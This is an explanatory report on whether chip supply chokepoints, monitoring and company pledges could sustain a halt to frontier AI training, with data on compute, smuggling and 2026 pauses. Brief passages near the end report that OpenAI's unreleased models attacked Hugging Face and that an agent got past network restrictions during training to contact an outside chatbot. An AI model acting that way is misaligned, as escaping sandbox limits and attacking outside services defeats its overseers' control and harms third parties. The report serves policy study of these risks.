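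By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was probably running, and the rest was awaiting installation. An earlier Epoch count of 15 million implied power demand of over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

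Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, one of its competitors. A government could therefore stop OpenAI's training by giving an order either to OpenAI or to the few companies that rent chips to it.

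### The minimum cut

| Stage | Main suppliers | Leader's share | Governments with authority | Rough time to replace the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss | 100% | Germany | A decade or more |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands | A decade or more |
| Advanced logic fabs | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 72.5% of all contract chipmaking | Taiwan, South Korea, US | 2–5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50% | South Korea, US | 2–3 years |
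| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Nearly all, for leading AI chips | Taiwan | 1–3 years |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | Over 80% | US, China | 1–2 years |
| Data centres | Five American firms and many others | About 25% (Google) | Mostly US | Months |
| Frontier models | Three to seven or more developers | 10–15% of computing power (OpenAI) | US, perhaps China and others | Months |

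*Governments are those of the firms' home countries. The time for EUV equipment is a forecast by supporters of a halt. The other times are rough guesses from how fast firms have recently expanded and how closely their competitors follow them.*

Either Zeiss or ASML could halt the supply of new EUV machines on its own. TSMC could do the same for the leading American chips by stopping its packaging, and Taiwan's government could also shut down that packaging.

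Halting the supply of all the world's AI chips would require blocking it in at least two places, because China has a partly separate supply chain. Huawei sells its own AI chips, and SMIC's fabs do not need EUV machines. If Taiwan closed TSMC's packaging lines, the Chinese supply chain would keep running unless China's government agreed to shut it down or foreign suppliers withheld equipment until SMIC's machines wore out.

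During a shortage, the remaining suppliers can't expand quickly, so even a partial cut in supply has a large effect. If SK Hynix stopped making high-bandwidth memory, the world would lose about half its supply until Samsung and Micron built more production lines. South Korea's government could remove about 83 per cent of supply by stopping both SK Hynix and Samsung. Halting production completely would require the United States to stop Micron as well, but South Korea alone could impose a drastic slowdown for perhaps two or three years.

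### How soon a closure would affect training

A closure at ASML would take the longest to affect AI training, possibly years, unless ASML also stopped servicing its machines. Chipmakers would keep the machines they already have, and ASML's upgrades can help those machines process more wafers. AI chip designers could also outbid phone makers for existing capacity. They used about a ninth of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, so in principle they could expand ninefold without another EUV machine. Memory would probably run short first, though some production lines can switch products. SK Hynix, for example, moved capacity to ordinary memory when its newest high-bandwidth memory was late.

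Closing TSMC's packaging lines would stop most new AI chips within months, but training would continue on the chips already sold. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI hardware at the end of 2025. If no more hardware could be added and both companies kept quadrupling their computing power each year, as OpenAI had been doing, they would be using half of the world's hardware after 8 to 10 months and all of it after 14 to 16 months. Their share has probably grown since 2025, which would shorten these times. Chips awaiting installation would lengthen them. The closure would therefore begin to slow the leaders within about a year.

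It would not stop them from repeating what they can already do. Even if each of the 100,000 chips in Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra were as powerful as five H100s, they would equal about 3 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running at the end of 2025, so the existing stock could support many such runs at once.

Buyers can also stockpile if they expect their supply to be cut off. Epoch estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American export controls took effect. If each AI chip needed eight stacks, that would be enough for almost 900,000 chips.

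Only the data centres offer a quick way to stop training. An American order to the five largest owners could reach 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power almost immediately, although some of their sites are in other countries.

### How many developers are at the frontier

Epoch AI estimates the hardware available to the five developers that probably have the most. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had over 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind used perhaps slightly less than half of Google's 4 million or so, and Meta's laboratory probably had less than OpenAI. These figures are tentative. The OpenAI figure comes from the electrical capacity of its data centres, and part of the evidence on Anthropic is an internal memo by OpenAI, its main competitor.

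The companies with the most chips don't necessarily have the best models, so counting frontier developers by hardware can give a different result from counting them by ability. Epoch's post treats OpenAI and Anthropic as the leaders, with Google DeepMind behind them in some kinds of programming but still in contention. If these three make up the frontier, all of it belongs to American companies, though Google DeepMind is based in London. To halt their work, all three firms would have to agree or the US government would have to order it, and Britain would have to stop any DeepMind work that the US could not.

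If the frontier includes every developer within six months of the leaders, the count is larger and much less certain. Amodei estimates that the top American labs are all within this range. If xAI and Meta both count as top labs, including them brings the total to five. Bellamy estimates that his Emirati-backed institute is six months behind, and Amodei estimates that the best Chinese developers are six months behind or slightly more. These include DeepSeek, whose open-weight models Epoch describes as not far behind the leaders in quality. If the institute and DeepSeek were both just within six months, the frontier would include at least seven developers under three governments.

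Both estimates come from people with a stake in the result. Bellamy is judging his own institute's model, and Amodei argues for slowing AI partly on the grounds that China is close behind. An error of two or three months in either estimate would change the count.

The risk of a holdout depends on how many developers the definition includes. If each developer had an independent 5 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be 14 per cent with three developers and 30 per cent with seven. The right cut-off depends on how long the halt is meant to last. A three-month pause might need to bind only the leaders, since developers six months behind could not catch up in that time. In a two-year halt, they could catch up, and so could firms that nobody now considers close to the frontier. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, train their own models and already have enormous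 numbers of chips.

Some of these counts may shrink. In an illustration by Epoch, the top two developers start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Other developers would then find it harder to rent enough chips to keep up, unless better methods reduced the number they needed.

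### How the United States and China compare

MUFG, citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's frontier AI computing power, China 15 per cent, the European Union less than 5 per cent and all other countries 5 per cent. The American figure is consistent with the ownership data, in which the five largest owners held 71 per cent and xAI's two main data centres would add about 3 per cent, before counting smaller American firms. But national shares can be counted by ownership or by location, and a chip in an American company's data centre in Europe or Asia is American only by ownership.

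China probably had more hardware than OpenAI at the end of 2025, although Fithian told Nautilus that it has less. A 15 per cent share of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents then running would have given China 1.8 to 2.4 million, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. Fithian's claim would have been true only if China's share was below about 11 to 14 per cent, depending on the total.

But Fithian was speaking in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI's computing power had been growing faster than the world's. If it continued to quadruple each year while the world's tripled, OpenAI would have had about 5 million H100-equivalents by October. China would have had between 4 and 6 million if it kept its 15 per cent share. These estimates are too close to show which total is larger. Export controls may have reduced China's share, while smuggled chips, which Epoch AI leaves out of its Chinese figures, would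 increase it. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The estimates do support the conclusion that one American company has roughly as much AI hardware as the whole of China.

Even so, China has enough hardware for a frontier training run. A run on 100,000 chips, each as powerful as five H100s, would use less than a third of the lowest estimate of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025. A Chinese developer would have to take the chips from other users and gather them in one place. A halt would still have to rely on inspectors or on China's own restraint.

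### Concentrated training and dispersed use

New advanced chips come from a few firms, and probably fewer than ten developers can do the largest training runs. Much of the rest of AI is already widespread. The transformer, the basic design behind today's chatbots, is public knowledge. Epoch notes that the same design has improved models in biology, robotics and audio, and Instagram's recommendation systems. Existing copies of open-weight models such as DeepSeek's would remain even if a chip factory closed. Hundreds of millions of people use frontier models, mostly through companies that would have strong reasons to keep serving them.

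Even the chips are more widely shared than the list of leading developers suggests. The five developers with the most hardware probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, advertising, search and other uses. A ban on frontier training would not restrict most of these activities, and it could help some smaller developers. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. If a halt stopped the leaders from training, the owners of the chips they rent would look for new customers. Unless serving existing models used up the spare capacity, rents would fall and any developer the halt did not cover could afford a larger training run.

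## How long a hold over the supply of AI chips would last

A halt that relied on a few chip suppliers would last until someone replaced those suppliers or learned to manage with fewer chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, which has tested how hard the suppliers are to replace.

These export controls are the closest thing to a real test of cutting the supply of AI chips, but they have a different purpose from a halt. The American government wants to hold back one rival while its own companies keep building. Nvidia could therefore lawfully sell a server to a buyer in Malaysia that it could not sell to one in China. Under a worldwide halt, neither buyer could order the server, so smugglers would have fewer servers to divert. But a halt also has less room for error, because it fails if anyone has enough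 chips for one dangerous training run, while the controls succeed as long as China ends up with far fewer chips than the United States.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

In an indictment from the autumn of 2026, prosecutors accuse the owner of a Californian computer company of sending China more than $300 million of restricted hardware through Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One order of 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $7.6 million, went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The indictment alleges that soon afterwards an associate told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China.

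Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000. That is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that it got roughly 1.2 million in those two ways. Smuggled chips would then make up a third of China's total on the median estimate, a fifth on the lowest and more than half on the highest.

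Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the model. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count, so outsiders cannot easily check its figure.

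Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which until recently was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Chinese companies, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could find only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if none were smuggled, Nvidia at first could not locate about 50,000 chips that belonged to a known customer.

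Licensed sales have been much smaller. The United States began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in December 2025, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have arrived.

In November 2026 the American government moved against both smuggling and renting. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre worldwide that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, and the rule can apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to such a company. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most shipments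 to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, too recently to know how well it works.

### Whether the controls delayed China or spurred it on

Controls on chipmaking machines seem to have worked better than controls on chips. A smuggler can relabel a crate of servers, but an EUV machine is much harder to hide and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes SMIC's failure to advance beyond 7-nanometre chips to the equipment controls. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia had weakened most of these chips to comply with the controls. Chinese developers bought them anyway,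 which suggests that Huawei could not yet meet their needs.

The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. It forecasts that Huawei's total computing power would drop from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, even if Huawei's output rose from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. The Council was arguing for keeping the controls, and it based these forecasts on assumed production figures.

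Huawei's share falls in the forecast because Nvidia grows faster. That decline would reassure the American government but would matter less for a halt. If a halt stopped Nvidia but China did not take part, Huawei could still make millions of chips. Each would be weaker than Nvidia's, but together they would be enough for large training runs.

Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports the Chinese government's claim that the controls have strengthened the country's own AI industry. The controls gave Huawei and SMIC customers who might otherwise have preferred foreign suppliers. They also gave China a stronger reason to develop its own extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working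 chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. After that, China would still have to make the machines reliable and build them in quantity.

The export controls probably left China with fewer and worse chips in the 2020s, but they may also have encouraged it to replace its foreign suppliers, which could leave it less dependent on them in the 2030s. Nobody can observe how fast China's chip industry would have developed without the controls, and China had been subsidising it for years before 2022. Methamphetamine makers also looked for new ingredients when the old ones ran short, but developing a substitute for an EUV lithography machine takes far longer than finding another cold medicine to use.

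The controls seem to have affected AI models less than chips. The United States has about five times China's AI computing power, yet Amodei estimates that its lead in models is rarely more than a year. Better methods could explain much of the difference. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, a developer with a fifth of the leader's chips can match the leader's current model about eleven months later. Chinese developers can also train their models on answers from American models. Without the controls, there might be no gap at all, so the small gap doesn't prove that the controls failed.

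### How better methods reduce the number of chips needed

A chokepoint limits how many chips a developer can get, but not how well the developer uses them. Suppose that a training run needs 100,000 H100s today, and that better methods cut this number by a factor of r each year. In the estimates that Barnett cites, r is between 3 and 60. After t years, a developer can reach the same ability in the same training time with

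100,000 / r^t

chips of the same kind. The time until 1,000 chips are enough is therefore log 100 / log r, which is about 4.2 years if r is 3, 2.6 years if r is 6 and 1.1 years if r is 60.

| Chips needed | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 6 times a year | Falling 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
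| 16 | 8.0 years | 4.9 years | 2.1 years |

*Time until a run that needs 100,000 chips today needs only the number shown.*

The last row uses the largest number of H100s that the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored. At the slowest rate, someone could repeat today's 100,000-chip run within that limit after eight years.

The table's figures depend on progress continuing at a steady rate and helping small runs as much as large ones. Some methods may work well only with many chips, in which case the later rows would take longer to reach. But a patient developer could manage with fewer chips by training for longer.

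A halt could slow this progress. Developers made much of it while testing new ideas on a growing supply of chips. With fewer chips for experiments and no prospect of selling a better model, companies would probably fund less research. Governments could also ban the research directly. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, and notes that so few people can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

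AI itself could speed up the research. A model that could do AI research would need only inference to do it, and most plans for a halt would allow inference. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists one possible safeguard, which is for developers to include a ban on speeding up AI research in the rules they write for their models' behaviour. But someone who downloaded an open-weight model could retrain it to ignore the ban.

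Changes in the speed of research could easily matter more than the details of chip policy. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, 1,000 chips will be enough in 4.2 years. That wait would rise to 8.4 years if a halt made research half as fast, and fall to 1.4 years if AI made it three times as fast.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest that stopping AI chip production worldwide might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research or control of existing chips. They reason that the necessary hardware may not exist yet. That seems optimistic unless research slows sharply. If better methods made training 3 times as efficient each year, then after ten years the existing chips could do as much training as 59,000 times as many chips could today. Barnett's later view, that a long halt would need limits on research, fits these figures better.

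### The size at which data centres become hard to find

As dangerous training runs need fewer chips, inspectors have to look for smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could still monitor declared chips and track new ones from the factory even if a dangerous run needed fairly few chips, though undeclared chips are the main weakness in this monitoring.

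They estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling outside. In one test, a program for finding data centres in satellite images detected every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

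Electricity records have a similar limit. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt. Inspectors could visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, but covering the smaller ones too would take far more people, and a hidden site might not be listed.

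Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could still find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. If someone did try, they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Sales records would help inspectors track down chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips are especially likely to be among those missing, because they often leave no formal records.

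The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If it is roughly right, and a dangerous run needed 100,000 H100s when a halt began, it would take between seven months and two years before such a run could fit in a data centre that inspectors might miss. If the run needed a million H100s, it would take twice as long.

The new American limit of 750 H100s for remote customers is well below the size that satellites reliably detect, so the government will have to rely on data centres to identify their customers and those customers' owners. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such information the United States cannot know how China uses its computing power.

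Inspectors would miss some purchases no matter how good the records were. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months, as part of much larger contracts. That is too few to matter for frontier training today, but more than the MIRI agreement's limit of 16 H100s.

### How governments could lose the option of a halt

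Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including the spread of hidden chips and the improvement of methods. He rates each by how easily governments could reverse it.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Evaders defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
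| Limits on training | | Developers spread training over many small sites; bans on research fail | Methods keep improving; a new approach needs far less computing power |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | |

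*Barnett's fifteen routes, grouped by his ratings.*

Losing track of chip production is in the middle column. Governments could in principle close or inspect a new factory, but they could not make people forget a better training method. The ratings are Barnett's judgements and are not based on measurements. They suggest that a halt could fail permanently even while ASML and TSMC still had no serious competitors.

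The routes also reinforce one another. For example, hidden chips become more dangerous as methods improve, because each hidden cluster can train a better model. Developers may also learn to divide one large training run among many small sites, each below the limit for inspection, and AI companies continue to publish research on how to do this. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but they would then have to inspect many more sites.

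Barnett doubts that anyone would recognise a point of no return before passing it, so he advises governments to act early. He would keep the supply chain concentrated by allowing exports of chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept inspections later. He would also have governments discourage chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large data centres. New chips would work only if they reported their location, although in 2025 Barnett and his colleagues judged that this technology had no working prototype.

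His advice on machines has the same drawback as the export controls, since a country that cannot buy the machines has more reason to build its own. Following it would still gain time if building them took decades. His advice on renting conflicts with current American policy. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia avoids the export controls, but the chips are in a data centre that inspectors can find. For a government preparing for a halt, that is better than having the same chips in an unknown warehouse in China.

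### Limits based on breakout time

Some supporters of a pause would base the rules on breakout time, the time a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep the country at least a year away from enough material for a bomb. One proposal for AI aims for two to three years, so that governments would probably still have at least a year to respond if the estimate was too high.

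Breakout time depends on the chips a violator has, the methods it knows and the model it starts from. A regulator could lengthen it by allowing fewer chips or permitting only weaker models. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips five months to train, a violator with 10,000 hidden chips would need 50 months, which would satisfy the proposal. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, a violator that started a year later would need about 17 months, and one that started after two years would need less than 6. For the breakout time to still be a year after those two years, the regulator would have to be confident that nobody had hidden more than about 4,600 chips.

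The calculation shows why a fixed cap on training might not stay safe for long. It also shows a weakness of the proposal, which is that regulators would have to estimate how far away an untested capability was. Such an estimate is easier for uranium, because an inspector can weigh it and having half the material for a bomb does not speed up production of the rest. A half-finished AI project, however, might produce a model that helps to complete it.

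Strict targets could also require developers to delete some of today's best models, if those models would speed up a violator's research. Deleting them would make a halt less attractive to their users and would not help if copies had already spread.

### What researchers would need to measure

If China and other outsiders could not make enough chips of their own, three quantities would largely determine how long a halt could hold. Let D be the number of chips a dangerous run needs when the halt begins, H the largest number that someone could keep hidden, and r the yearly factor by which better methods reduce the number needed. The halt could then hold for about

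log (D/H) / log r

years. With D at 100,000, H at 10,000 and r at 3, this is 2.1 years. If someone could hide 100,000 chips, the answer would be zero.

Researchers could measure r by training a model to the same standard every year with the best methods available and recording the computing power it took. They would need to repeat the test with small numbers of chips, and with only as much computing power for experiments as a halt would permit. The halt would last almost four times as long if r were 3 as it would if r were 60, so narrowing that range is important. Researchers would also need to track how much of the research AI was doing, since a rate measured while humans did the work could soon be out of date.

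To measure H, governments could hide test clusters of different sizes and ask inspectors to find them. Comparing all sales records with installed chips would show how many chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten admit they have little evidence on deliberate concealment, so such tests could change their conclusions in either direction.

D is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. An error in D has a limited effect, since raising D tenfold adds only about two years when r is 3. It would be a bigger mistake to assume that no dangerous model exists yet when one already does, because limits on training would then come too late.

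It is easier to check how long the suppliers themselves will stay irreplaceable. The most useful figures would be how many working AI chips China makes each month without new foreign equipment, how much high-bandwidth memory it makes for them, and how quickly both are growing. The number of Chinese EUV machines is a poor guide on its own, because a prototype can produce light for years without printing a useful chip.

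## Whether the few parties in AI would stop, and could check each other

Control over the chip supply helps only if governments and companies decide to use it. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that development should slow down, but they were still competing with one another. Their later actions are some evidence of how a small group behaves.

### What each company stopped

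| Date in 2026 | Event | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Nothing | |
| July | AI company employees publish an open letter | Nothing | |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Training of models it was preparing to release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI delays its largest planned run of that kind | One training run | Until 28 August |
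| August | Anthropic pauses some training | Its riskier training exercises | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI pauses again | Most work on its most capable models | No end date |
| September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Nothing | |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model | The first stage of training | At least six weeks |

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

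On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, count over a thousand signatories, and IFP, an American think tank, counts more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning research that AI systems do themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, which did not require them to stop anything. IFP finds the word "pacing" vague and suggests that the government specify in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. A company that did such research would then move staff and chips to safety work or to serving customers. Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so pacing need not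 mean a halt.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In the first, in July, OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when the rules require drivers to slow down and forbid overtaking. Siegler notes, however, that the AI companies had no formal agreement.

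On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and other work in which those models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards.

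Anthropic's delay in November was different because no accident prompted it. Amodei said the company wanted to meet a higher safety standard before pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), but smaller-scale research continued.

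Six weeks is short given the speed of Anthropic's progress. That autumn, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the earlier rate.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a developer slows down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race". Anthropic's delay is closer to the first. No company clearly gave up its position to a rival for the sake of safety in 2026.

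### How the other company heads replied

Amodei's first essay, on 12 September, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to match that commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also supported a slowdown and had already proposed a body to test frontier models across the industry.

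Even within one company, leaders can differ on how much needs to change. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and asked researchers to depart from the "default path" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

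Supporters of a slowdown proposed different limits. Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, called for a law to block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. It also proposed a "speed limit" on AI systems improving themselves, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI could become. A company that improved its models very quickly could break Amodei's speed limit while staying below OpenAI's limit on intelligence.

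The companies also risk breaking the law if they settle such differences among themselves. The four consumers who filed the antitrust suit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of making an illegal deal that would slow improvements to the AI subscriptions they pay for, WKAR reports. Any successful slowdown would slow those improvements. Public statements of support do not prove that the companies made a deal, but the suit gives their lawyers a reason to discourage private talks about training schedules. A law that set the limits would avoid this problem.

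### What companies and investors stand to lose

Training is so expensive that a slowdown could make an AI company more profitable. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 per cent of it went on serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). The other $6.5 billion or so went on training, research, free users and other costs. But training less would help Anthropic's finances only while its customers stayed, and many might leave if OpenAI kept improving its models. Each company would therefore gain more from a slowdown if its rivals joined.

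Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors approved, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and investors also expected them to join a major stock index, which would force some funds to buy them. AI and chip shares had fallen around the world after Amodei's September essay, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Chip shares recovered within about a week. Chipmakers have more reason than AI companies to fear a slowdown, because AI companies would save money by buying fewer chips.

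Lenders also have a stake in whether AI companies stop. Companies issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, Világgazdaság reports. The largest cloud companies issued $279 billion of it, over two and a half times their total for 2025. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre has to pay interest even if nobody is training models there. Renting out the chips to run existing models would help it pay, if there were enough customers.

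OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, so it depends on investors who expect its models to keep improving. A long halt would be harder for it to survive than a two-week pause, unless the halt cut its training costs quickly enough.

### What the American government has done

President Trump rejects the idea of slowing AI. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

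The government has nevertheless shown how quickly it can act. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users, including the company's foreign employees, from two of its models. Anthropic then withdrew both models from every customer. The order applied to the use of finished models, not to training, but it shows how much a government can do when a model has only one supplier.

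The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already use such power to slow training. It suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. Auditors inside the companies would check that they complied. The rule would also slow Chinese developers, because the American models they could copy or steal from would be less capable.

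So far the US government has given priority to military uses of AI. In February, Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. In May the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight other technology firms to put their AI on its classified networks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have also tried to use AI to make decisions faster. A government that expects AI to help it win a war will be reluctant to stop developing it while a rival continues.

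Other American politicians disagree with Trump. Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama, wants to negotiate a freeze with China that would last until both countries can be sure of keeping control of their most advanced models. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause.

### Chinese views and the talks with Washington

Some Chinese scholars question Anthropic's motives. In June the company published a report calling for a coordinated pause. Two weeks later, five researchers at a Fudan University governance centre noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing at a valuation close to $1 trillion three days before the report. The company released two new models five days after the report. The researchers also noted that Anthropic had reportedly sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency use its technology in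 offensive cyber operations.

The company's military work gives Chinese readers an understandable reason to suspect that a pause would mainly preserve an American lead. The Fudan researchers warn that proposals for a pause could become tools of geopolitical competition. We can't tell from the timing of the listing whether a pause would reduce the danger.

They also doubt that a pause would work. They say no independent body exists to check compliance, AI would change several times while diplomats negotiated, and no state wants to restrict itself. They add that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups are advancing the technology. Most of these groups could not afford a frontier training run today, so they matter mainly for a long halt.

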